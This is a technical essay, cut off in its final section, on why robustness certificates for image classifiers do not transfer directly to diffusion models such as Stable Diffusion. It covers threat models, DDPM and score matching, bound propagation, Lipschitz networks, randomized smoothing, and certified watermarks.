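# Why robustness certificates for classifiers do not carry over to diffusion models

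## What are a robustness certificate and a diffusion model?

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter what a machine-learning model does. Researchers can produce such proofs for image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck". A diffusion model produces new images by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, which turns a line of text into a picture, is the best-known open example. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Cert-LAS*, a paper on watermarking Stable Diffusion, that certification methods for classifiers do not transfer directly to diffusion models.

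In its introduction, the paper argues that certified watermarks from classifiers cannot simply be adapted to diffusion models, for two reasons. (A watermark here is a hidden signal by which an owner can recognise a stolen copy of a model.) First, diffusion models learn gradients of a log-density over a broad region of data, while classifiers rely on "low-dimensional decision boundaries". Second, certified training, which means training a network so that someone can later prove a certificate for it, takes too much computation at this scale. The paper's related-work section also argues that the classifier techniques "cannot be directly transferred", because diffusion models learn "score estimates over high-dimensional continuous distributions", which makes it harder both to keep the images good and to do the certified training.

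Both passages motivate a new method. The paper's theorems concern the watermark. They cover a threshold for declaring ownership, the size of weight change the watermark survives, and the tightness of that bound. None of them shows that a classifier method must fail on a diffusion model. The references cited for the claim support its description of what diffusion models learn, but the paper gives no proof that classifier methods therefore "cannot be directly transferred."

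Strictly, the claim covers only watermark certificates, which deal with changes to a model's weights. But the reasons offered for it are general, and if they are good, they should also count against certificates for changed images and changed prompts. The word "directly" limits the claim too, since Qi and colleagues go on to build a certificate for Stable Diffusion from randomized smoothing, a classifier technique that studies a model's outputs under added Gaussian noise.

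### A proof, as against a record of survived attacks

Qi and colleagues define certified robustness as a guarantee that a model's output stays the same under any perturbation inside a provable region. A complete certificate must therefore include both the property that holds and the set of changes it holds for. Some certificates are exact, while others rely on random sampling and hold at a stated confidence, such as 99.9 per cent.

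A certificate for a classifier might guarantee that a photograph keeps the label "cat" under every change of Euclidean length up to 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. That 0.5 is the certified radius. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Within this radius, an attacker could change one value by 0.5, half its range, or change every value by about 0.0013, a third of one brightness level on an ordinary screen. The certificate covers these and all other changes within the radius. Testing could not check them all, because there are infinitely many.

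Testing gives a different kind of evidence from a certificate, and it can badly overestimate robustness. Qi and colleagues tested SleeperMark, a diffusion watermark without a certificate, by shifting the model's weights. Random shifts noticeably reduced detection of the watermark only when their magnitude reached 0.009. When they shifted the weights in the direction that hurts detection most, a magnitude of 0.0003 caused significant damage. Testing only with random shifts would therefore have made the watermark seem thirty times more robust than it was. The 0.0003 figure comes from one attack, and a better attack might need an even smaller shift.

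Work on classifiers has run into the same trouble. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that still get the right label, falls substantially once the attack averages over the randomness in the defence. Testing therefore gives an upper bound on a model's true robustness, and stronger attacks can only lower that bound. A certificate instead gives a lower bound, though the same paper notes that certified defences often run slowly, or hold up less well against actual attacks than models trained on attacked examples. A model without a certificate isn't necessarily fragile, because there may be a proof that nobody has found.

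### What the attacker may change

A robustness certificate is hard to interpret without its threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change and by how much. For image classifiers, the attacker can usually change the pixels of the input, but diffusion models have more places to attack.

- The input image. Diffusion models take one when a user asks for an edit to an existing picture, and the natural measure of change is the same distance in pixel values as for a classifier.
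- The prompt. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety in diffusion models, describes an attack in which five altered characters substantially shift the images from Stable Diffusion. An attacker may not even be necessary. *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding Level Augmentation* (2025) finds that minor edits to the text can badly distort pictures from two later versions, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3. One can count changed characters, or measure how far the numerical encoding of the text has moved.
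- The starting noise. It normally comes from a random number generator, so this attack requires some control over how the model runs. The survey lists it beside the prompt as a way in.
- The weights, meaning the numbers that training has fixed inside the network. A thief with a copy of the model can alter them at leisure, and this is the threat in *Cert-LAS*. The lay summary of *Cert-LAS* on the conference website puts the promise simply: nobody can erase the watermark while the tampering stays within a measurable limit.
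- The training data. Here an attacker slips altered examples into the collection before training begins. The measure is how many examples changed, or how much, and a certificate has to cover everything the training run could have produced from them.

A certificate for one item on this list does not cover the others. For example, a proof that a watermark survives changes to the model's weights does not limit how much five characters in the prompt can change the output.

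### How a diffusion model learns

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) set out the version on which much later work builds, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model or DDPM. Its training begins by ruining good images. Write a clean image as a long list of numbers $x_0$. The noised copy at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

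Here $\epsilon$ is a list of independent Gaussian random numbers, the same length as the image, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer fixes in advance and that shrinks as $t$ grows. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, the image and the noise each have a weight of about 0.71. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, the image's weight is 0.1 and the noise's is above 0.99. By the last step, almost nothing of the image remains. This forward process involves no learning. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equation but writes $\bar\alpha_t$ for what is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ here.

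At each noise level the noised images follow some probability distribution with density $p_t$. The score is the gradient of its logarithm:

$$s(x,t) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x).$$

You can picture it as an arrow at every possible image, pointing in the direction in which the probability of noised images rises fastest. Each arrow has as many components as the image has values. Following the arrows from a noisy starting point, as the noise level gradually falls, leads to a point near real pictures.

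Why learn the arrows and leave the density alone? The trouble with the density is that it has to add up to one. Suppose a network assigned each image an energy $E(x)$, low for likely images and high for unlikely ones. The density would be

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-E(x)}\,dx,$$

and $Z$ is an integral over every possible image, which nobody can compute in hundreds of thousands of dimensions. Taking the logarithm gives $-E(x) - \log Z$. Since $Z$ is the same for all images, its gradient with respect to $x$ is zero, and the score is just $-\nabla_x E(x)$. The impossible integral has dropped out.

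In principle, adding up the score along a line from a reference image recovers the log-density, up to a constant, as Lai and colleagues show. In practice, this takes many evaluations of the network, and the network's errors at every point on the line affect the result. Unlike a classifier, which outputs a confidence for each label, a score network outputs a direction and no estimate of how probable the image is.

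Adding Gaussian noise also ensures that the score exists everywhere. Real photographs fill only a very small part of the space of all pixel values, and outside that part the score of the clean data may not exist. The noise spreads the distribution over the whole space.

There remains the problem that nobody knows the true score, so a network has nothing to copy. The way round it is to train on a question whose answer the trainer does know. Take an image, add noise, and have the network $\epsilon_\theta$ predict the noise:

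$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \mathbb E_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert_2^2\,\right].$$

Many combinations of clean image and noise could have produced the same $x_t$, and the prediction with the least squared error is the average of the noise over all of them, $\mathbb E[\epsilon \mid x_t]$. That average turns out to be the score in disguise:

$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x_t) = -\frac{\mathbb E[\epsilon \mid x_t]}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

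So a network that predicts noise well has learned the score, up to a known factor. *Spatio-temporal Latent Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Reduced-order Modeling* (2026) applies the same noising equation and loss beyond images, to simulations of dynamical systems.

The $\mathbb E$ in the loss means that training reduces an error averaged over images, noise draws and steps. In *Score-based generative models are provably robust*, Mimikos-Stamatopoulos, Zhang and Katsoulakis (2024) prove that a small average squared error in the score leads to a generated distribution close to the real one. They measure closeness mainly by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. They use "robust" to mean robust to estimation errors, such as those caused by a finite training set or a network of limited capacity.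 Their theorem does not involve an adversary, so it gives no certificate against attacks.

### From noise to a picture

To generate an image, the sampler draws pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards. With $\alpha_t$ for the factor that a single step contributes to $\bar\alpha_t$, each DDPM update is

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z,$$

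where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. The step subtracts some of the predicted noise, rescales the result and puts a little randomness back. Early steps fix the overall layout of the picture and later ones fill in the detail.

DDPM typically takes 1,000 steps, according to Lai and colleagues, and each step runs the full network on the output of the previous one. The steps have to be small because the update treats the reverse step as Gaussian, which is nearly true only when the forward step added little noise. Better numerical solvers reduce the number of steps considerably, and some newer generators need only one or a few.

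In the limit of infinitely many tiny steps, the process becomes a differential equation. Let $f(x,t)$ describe how the forward process shrinks the image and $g(t)$ how fast it adds noise. Generation then means solving, backwards in time,

$$dx = \left[f(x,t) - g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\right]dt + g(t)\,d\bar w,$$

in which $d\bar w$ stands for a continuous supply of fresh randomness. A second equation has no random term:

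$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x,t) - \tfrac12\, g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x).$$

Given the exact score and the same starting distribution, the deterministic and stochastic samplers produce the same distribution of images at every noise level, although the individual images differ. With the deterministic sampler, the prompt and starting noise fully determine the image, so we can ask how much the image changes when either one changes. The stochastic sampler produces a new image on each run, even with the same prompt and starting noise, so a certificate has to be about the distribution of images rather than a single output.

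An encoder turns the text prompt into a list of numbers, and the network predicts the noise from both the noisy image and that list. This amounts to learning a separate score for each prompt. Most systems then strengthen the prompt's effect with classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and multiplies the difference between the two predictions by a factor greater than one. This makes pictures follow the text more closely, but it also magnifies any difference that a changed prompt makes to the prediction.

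Stable Diffusion uses latent diffusion, which Robin Rombach and co-authors introduced in 2021. A separate network compresses the image into a latent, and all the noising and denoising happens on the latent. A decoder then turns the final latent back into pixels. In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values and its latent has 16,384, a forty-eighth as many. The equations above stay the same, with $x$ as the latent, but a guarantee about latents would have to be extended through the decoder to cover pictures.

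### Whether the pictures are any good

A model that returned the same grey square for every prompt would be perfectly robust, because its output would never change. Any robustness certificate for a generator therefore needs to be reported with a measure of fidelity, which is how realistic the images are and how well they follow the prompt. For classifiers, the corresponding measure is accuracy, which is much easier to measure because each test image has a right answer.

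The standard measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. One passes a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through Inception, an image-recognition network, and records its internal features. The next step summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features, and the FID is the distance between the two summaries:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

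with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. Ho and colleagues reached 3.17 on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny pictures, which was the state of the art in 2020. Qi and colleagues measure 25.23 for the unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4, on 50,000 images generated from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. That doesn't make Stable Diffusion the worse model. The reference images differ, and an FID is comparable only with others from the same set-up.

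FID is calculated without the prompt, so Qi and colleagues add the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its text, and DreamSim, which estimates how different two images look to a person. They use DreamSim to compare images from the watermarked model with images from the original model.

Fidelity scores such as FID are averages or other summaries over many images. If a model fails badly on five prompts out of 50,000, its FID will barely change, but those five failures are what a certificate is meant to rule out. A good fidelity score is therefore not evidence of robustness, and a model with an excellent certificate could still produce poor images.

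### One label, or a draw from a distribution

A classifier for ImageNet, a standard benchmark, typically takes in 150,528 pixel values and returns one of 1,000 labels. Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, takes in a prompt and some noise and returns 786,432 pixel values. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, a prompt $p$ determines a distribution $P_\theta(\cdot \mid p)$ over $[0,1]^{C\times H\times W}$, the space of all images with $C$ colour channels, height $H$ and width $W$. Each generated image is one draw from this distribution.

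A classifier's label is constant within regions of its input space and changes only at the boundaries between them. Most small changes to a picture therefore leave the label the same, and a certificate proves that no boundary lies within a given radius of the picture. In a generator, a slight change to the encoded prompt or to the weights shifts nearly every pixel by a tiny amount, so no useful generator could meet a requirement that its output stay exactly the same, at any radius above zero. A certificate for a generator has to guarantee something weaker, such as that the picture changes by no more than a set distance, or that a yes-or-no test on the picture gives the same answer.

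A classifier differs from a diffusion model in having a short list of possible answers. The phrase "low-dimensional decision boundaries" somewhat obscures this difference. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, the boundary between "cat" and "dog" is generally a surface of 150,527 dimensions. People certify classifiers even though their inputs are high-dimensional too.

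## How are classifiers certified, and up to what size?

The easiest classifier to certify has a flat decision boundary. For example, a classifier might compute $w\cdot x+b$ for an image $x$ and label the image "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" if negative. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is $|w\cdot x+b|/\lVert w\rVert$. With $w=(3,4)$ and a result of 1, that distance is 0.2, so no change shorter than 0.2 can alter the label. This certificate is exact, because some changes only slightly longer than 0.2 do alter the label.

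A deep network's decision boundary is far more complicated. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains that deciding exactly whether any change within a given limit alters the label is NP-complete, even for plain networks of ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero). The computing time can therefore rise steeply as the network grows. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that exact methods had by then reached networks of about 100,000 units.

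Researchers mostly settle for a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. If they prove that the boundary is at least 0.2 away, no perturbation smaller than 0.2 can change the label. The true distance may be larger, such as 0.5. The three main ways to get such a bound are bound propagation, Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomized smoothing.

All of these certification methods prove that a label is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier confidently calls a truck a cat, a certificate proves that it will also call every picture within a certain distance of that one a cat. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that are both correctly labeled and certified at a given radius.

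### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts with a range for every pixel value and computes a guaranteed range for every unit, layer by layer, up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other label, no picture within the starting ranges can change the answer. The method suits threat models that limit the change to each pixel separately, which the literature calls $\ell_\infty$ limits. (Limits on Euclidean length are $\ell_2$ limits.)

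For example, a classifier might receive a picture with two pixels, $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.4$. One unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)=1.0$, another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)=0.2$, and the lead of "cat" over "dog" is the first minus the second, or 0.8. If each pixel can move by up to 0.1, the first unit stays between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second between 0 and 0.4. The lead is therefore at least $0.8-0.4=0.4$, which is positive, so the label is certified.

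With changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, the first unit can fall to 0.5 and the second can rise to 0.7, so the guaranteed lead is $-0.2$ and the certificate fails. The label is still safe, because the true minimum lead is 0.3. The calculation paired the lowest value of one unit with the highest value of the other, and no single picture produces both.

This slack passes into the next layer, where it grows. More careful versions track some of the relations between units, which tightens the ranges but takes more computation. Training can also help by steering the network towards weights that give tight ranges, but this has a drawback. Cohen and colleagues point out that many of the weights end up at exactly zero in networks trained for a related method based on relaxed optimisation. They also note that these methods assume particular kinds of network or need a lot of adaptation for each new one.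 In 2019, nobody had made them work on a network capable of classifying ImageNet images.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

The Lipschitz approach replaces all those ranges with one number. If a network has Lipschitz constant $L$, a change of length $r$ in the picture moves its list of scores by at most $Lr$. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most $\sqrt2\,Lr$, the worst case being that one score falls while the other rises by the same amount. So if $F_A$ is the top score and $F_B$ the runner-up, the label is safe up to

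$$R=\frac{F_A(x)-F_B(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Once $L$ is known, the certificate takes a single forward pass, meaning one run of the picture through the network.

A usable $L$ is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid bound, but usually one that is far too large. Twenty layers that can each stretch distances by a factor of 1.5 give a bound of about 3,300, even if the network as a whole never stretches distances nearly that much. Designers avoid this problem by building networks in which every layer has a constant of 1, typically using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length.

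A large lead says little about robustness unless the constant $L$ is known. Brau and colleagues plot two networks around the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network has a lead of 10.2 there but loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network with $L=1$ has a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula requires a lead of only 0.34. Certified training for such networks consists largely of increasing the lead while $L$ stays fixed.

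The constraint rules out useful parts of modern networks, including attention, the central mechanism of transformers. Attention multiplies functions of the input together, so no finite $L$ covers all inputs. Researchers have designed Lipschitz substitutes for it, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. This matters for image generators such as Stable Diffusion, whose network also uses attention.

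A certificate also depends on the program that computes it. Many programs estimate $L$ by a procedure that approaches the true value from below. If the procedure stops early, $L$ is too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers found exploitable flaws in the reference code of an existing method while formally verifying a certifier. In one demonstration, the flawed code certified 98.42 per cent of a test set at a radius of 1.58, although many adversarial examples existed within that radius.

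### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing requires no knowledge of the network's internals, so the base model $f$ can be any classifier. The smoothed model $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often to noisy copies $x+\varepsilon$ of the picture $x$, where $\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$. The certified radius comes from a short argument by Cohen and colleagues, which is easiest to follow with two labels.

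Let $p$ be the probability that $f$ answers "cat" on a noisy copy of the picture $x$, and suppose an attacker changes $x$ to $x+\delta$. The noisy copies are now centred on $x+\delta$, and the smoothed model still answers "cat" if $f$ does so on more than half of them. Since we know only $p$ about $f$, we need to find the smallest that share could be for any $f$ with the same $p$.

The worst-case base model is the one whose probability of outputting "cat" falls most when the center of the noise moves from $x$ to $x+\delta$. It outputs "cat" with probability $p$ around $x$, but does so on the pictures that become rarer by the largest factor after the move. That factor depends only on a picture's position along the direction of $\delta$. The worst-case model therefore has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, which reduces the problem from 150,528 dimensions to one.

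Along that line, the noise is an ordinary Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $\Phi$ for the normal cumulative distribution function, the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below a given value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ for its inverse. The boundary must lie at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, since that is what gives "cat" a probability of $p$. Moving the centre of the noise by $\lVert\delta\rVert$ towards the boundary lowers the probability to

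$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half exactly when $\lVert\delta\rVert<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so the certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is 1.16 when $p=0.99$, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.326, and 0.64 when $p=0.9$. The noise is far larger than either radius, with a typical length of about 194 on a 224 by 224 image with three colour channels.

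With more than two labels, the same formula works if all the rival labels are treated as one. Given a separate probability $p_B$ for the runner-up, the radius becomes $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified from the same information, because for any longer change, some base model with the same probabilities has a smoothed label that flips.

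In practice nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each picture through the base model and used a statistical lower bound on $p$, which leaves at most a 0.1 per cent chance that the stated radius is too large. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is about 0.99993, which limits the radius to roughly 3.8 times $\sigma$. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. The base model also has to train on noisy pictures, because a model trained only on clean ones may label the noisy copies badly, which lowers $p$.

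Smoothing is related to the Lipschitz approach, but its Lipschitz constant comes from the noise instead of being built into the network. Brau and colleagues show that, for any base model, the transformed probability $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ after smoothing changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance.

### What the methods have in common

All three methods rely on a finite list of labels. For an ImageNet picture, bound propagation and the Lipschitz formula only have to compare the top score with 999 others. Smoothing depends on the list even more, because it counts votes for each answer. A base model that returned a picture would almost never give the same answer twice, so no answer could win a majority.

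Lipschitz and smoothing certificates both reduce the problem to a single margin. In the Lipschitz formula, the margin is the top score's lead over the runner-up, and in smoothing it is the amount by which $p$ exceeds one half. Dividing the margin by how fast it can shrink gives a radius. The certifier therefore needs only one number, the distance to the boundary. This may be the most charitable reading of the phrase "low-dimensional decision boundaries" in Qi and colleagues.

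The third shared feature is that a classifier usually answers in one forward pass. Bound propagation and Lipschitz products lose precision with every layer, so using a single pass limits how much they lose. For smoothing, the number of passes affects only the amount of compute needed. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for "any deterministic or random function" that returns a label, so it would still apply if the base model ran a network a thousand times before answering.

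### Why smoothing gives weak per-pixel guarantees

The formula for the smoothing radius doesn't include the number of pixels. But the radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and attackers often work within a limit per pixel. Changing all $d$ pixel values by $a$ gives a change of length $a\sqrt d$. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, $\sqrt d$ is 388, so an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to $1/388$ per pixel value, or about 0.66/255.

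A common benchmark limit on perturbations is 8/255 per pixel. Guaranteeing it by this route requires an $\ell_2$ radius of about 12.2, which at $p=0.99$ means noise with $\sigma$ above 5. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so the noise's standard deviation would be more than five times that range.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) prove in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that other kinds of noise mostly can't do better. They consider noise drawn independently for each pixel and assume the certifier knows only the base model's vote shares. The certificate must then hold for every base model with those vote shares, including one that depends only on the sum of all the pixel values. Noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel moves this sum by only about $\sigma\sqrt d$, because most of it cancels out, while an attacker who adds $a$ to every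 pixel moves it by $ad$. The attacker can therefore change the prediction once $a$ is more than a modest multiple of $\sigma/\sqrt d$, so no certificate based only on vote shares can guarantee robustness to larger changes per pixel.

Kumar and colleagues show that Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best in a wide family of noise distributions. Uniform noise does worse, with a per-pixel radius that shrinks like $1/d$.

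*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to any noise distribution that protects every possible base model. Guaranteeing robustness to a fixed change per pixel requires noise that grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$ on 99 per cent of the pixels, and in large enough images this noise hides the content.

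Both results apply only to certifiers that treat the base model as a black box, so a certifier that uses more information about the model might prove a larger radius. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) names one attempt, double sampling, which also collects votes under a second noise distribution.

For Gaussian noise of a fixed $\sigma$, the certified $\ell_2$ radius has a ceiling of about $5\sigma$ at any picture size. Some papers overstate this limit. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) repeats a bound that contains a factor $1/\sqrt d$, and concludes that the $\ell_2$ radius also shrinks as pictures grow. But the bound multiplies $1/\sqrt d$ by the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. Nearly all Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions lies about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from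 the center, so the ball's radius grows with $\sqrt d$ and cancels the $1/\sqrt d$.

Cohen and colleagues observe that larger pictures stay recognisable under heavier noise. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224 by 224 picture gives a 56 by 56 picture with a quarter of the noise, so the larger picture can tolerate four times the $\sigma$ and be certified to four times the $\ell_2$ radius. Since $\sqrt d$ is also four times larger, the guarantee per pixel can stay the same as resolution grows.

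### How large are certified classifiers?

In 2023, classifiers with certificates that didn't depend on sampling were small. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, set the record at the time on CIFAR-10, a certified accuracy of 41.78 per cent against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. They added ten million generated pictures to the training data of a network whose Lipschitz constant is bounded for per-pixel changes. They left out ImageNet because certified accuracy without sampling was still close to random guessing there. For comparison, Brau and colleagues put the best uncertified accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured against known attacks, at 74 per cent.

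Progress was quicker for $\ell_2$ changes, where the usual test radius is 36/255, or about 0.14. At that radius, Altstidl and colleagues reached 69.05 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) soon raised this to 78.1 per cent, mainly by adding large orthogonal layers and using generated images more selectively.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) then trained much bigger Lipschitz-bounded networks, with one and two billion parameters. Earlier designs had to convert ordinary weights into orthogonal ones throughout training, which was slow. LipNeXt's training procedure moves the weights directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, and the network mixes neighbouring parts of the picture by shifting some of its channels sideways, which leaves lengths unchanged. The table compares its results with those of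 two earlier Lipschitz networks, LiResNet and BRONet (2025), and those of the smoothed classifier from 2019.

| Pictures and $\ell_2$ radius | Network | Parameters | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet, with generated pictures | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt, with generated pictures | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
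| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet, with generated pictures | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, 1 | Smoothed ResNet-50 (2019) | 26 million | 57% | 37% |

The largest certified classifier is now more than twice the size of the denoising network in Stable Diffusion v1.4, which has about 860 million parameters. Parameter count can therefore no longer explain why certificates do not extend beyond classifiers.

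Larger networks have improved certified accuracy less than one might hope, though. On ImageNet at 36/255, the two-billion-parameter network beats BRONet by 3.6 percentage points when neither uses generated pictures. With generated pictures, BRONet comes within half a point of it at less than a twentieth of the size. In a test on 400 of the ImageNet classes at radius 1, making LipNeXt four times wider, with about sixteen times as many parameters, raised certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. More data also helps, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 per cent.

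The radius has stayed small. An $\ell_2$ change of 36/255, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, is less than a tenth of a brightness level per pixel value. Even for changes that slight, the best network in the table has both the right label and a certificate for only 41 per cent of the pictures.

Smoothing does better at radius 1 on ImageNet, where a network of 26 million parameters reached 37 per cent in 2019. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists later results of up to 67.0 per cent, from a method that first uses a diffusion model to clean the noisy copies. But these certificates hold only at a stated confidence, and they are slow to compute. Plain smoothing takes about three minutes per picture, according to the same paper. Researchers therefore tend to test smoothing on samples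 of the ImageNet test set (Cohen and colleagues used 500 pictures).

Emmanouilidis and colleagues also report striking figures for a method of their own, including 78.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, where the best smoothing result they list is 60.2 per cent. I wouldn't count

 these as certificates in the strict sense, because the radii depend on an estimate of the encoder's Lipschitz constant, obtained by sampling. If the estimate is too low, the true radius is smaller than the stated one.

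### Certificates for changed weights

Attacks on watermarks target the model's weights. Qi and colleagues trace certified watermarks for classifiers to three papers: Bansal et al. (2022), IPCert by Jiang et al. (2023), and mollifier smoothing by Ren et al. (2023). All three adapt smoothing from inputs to weights.

The mathematics hardly changes. In a typical classifier watermark, the owner trains the network to give chosen wrong labels to a secret set of trigger pictures. Let $h(\theta)$ be the share of triggers that get their chosen label when the weights are $\theta$, and let $\hat h(\theta)$ be the average of $h$ over many copies of the network with Gaussian noise added to the weights. The Lipschitz property of smoothing then gives, for any change $\delta$ to the weights,

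$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\hat h(\theta+\delta)\big)\;\ge\;\Phi^{-1}\big(\hat h(\theta)\big)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose $\sigma=0.01$ and the noisy copies give, on average, 99 per cent of the triggers their chosen labels. If a thief moves the weights by a total distance of 0.01, that average is still at least 91 per cent. It can't fall below 50 per cent unless the change exceeds 0.023. To check a suspect network, the owner needs access to its weights to add the noise and take the same average.

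The problem with per-pixel limits is worse for weights, because networks have far more weights than pictures have pixels. In a network with ten million weights, a change of length 0.01 spread evenly comes to about three millionths per weight, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on every weight. A thief who fine-tunes the whole network could easily make a larger change. Ren and co-authors proposed mollifier smoothing to obtain a radius that doesn't shrink with the number of weights. The theorem of Blum and colleagues suggests why this is difficult, since under a per-coordinate limit no additive noise of fixed strength can give such a radius for every possible base model.

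The two kinds of certificate also require different computation. To certify a picture, one network can process thousands of noisy copies in batches. When the noise is in the weights, each sample is a new network that must label all the triggers, but the owner does this once per model rather than once per picture.

Qi and colleagues describe the three methods as built for "small-scale classifiers". The phrase describes where researchers have applied the methods, not a condition of the theorem. The inequality holds for any number of weights and any $h$ between 0 and 1, including one computed from the pictures a generator produces. Qi and colleagues rely on this for Stable Diffusion, using noise whose strength varies by layer.

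## What could a certificate for an image generator promise?

A certificate can't guarantee an unchanged picture from an image generator in the way that it guarantees an unchanged label from a classifier, whatever network the generator uses. If, with the starting noise held fixed, the picture stayed the same within some radius above zero around every prompt encoding, then every prompt would give the same picture, because one could move in a straight line between any two encodings in steps too short to change it. A classifier avoids this problem because its certified radius shrinks to zero at the boundaries between labels, and few pictures lie exactly on those boundaries.

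The requirement is still too strict after pixel values are rounded. Stored pictures use 256 levels per pixel value, so a generator's output is technically one item on a finite list, but a small change in the prompt encoding can still change which item it is. If the change shifts every value by a thousandth of a level, about one value in a thousand crosses a rounding threshold, or about 786 of the 786,432 values in a Stable Diffusion picture.

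Rounding doesn't make majority voting possible either, because it still leaves $256^{786{,}432}$ possible pictures. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, describe the same obstacle for models that answer questions about images, where the number of possible answers is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the maximum answer length.

*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) defines a specification as a set of inputs paired with a set of permissible outputs. For a classifier, the permissible outputs are those with the original label, but for a generator someone has to decide which changes to the output to allow.

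### Images, distributions and events

Write $G(e,z)$ for the picture that a generator makes from a prompt encoding $e$ and random noise $z$, which a number called the seed determines. Write $P_e$ for the distribution of pictures when $z$ is random. An attacker may change $e$ by any $\delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$. A certificate could then take one of these forms:

- An image guarantee limits the distance between two pictures with the same seed: $d\big(G(e,z),\,G(e+\delta,z)\big)\le\eta$.
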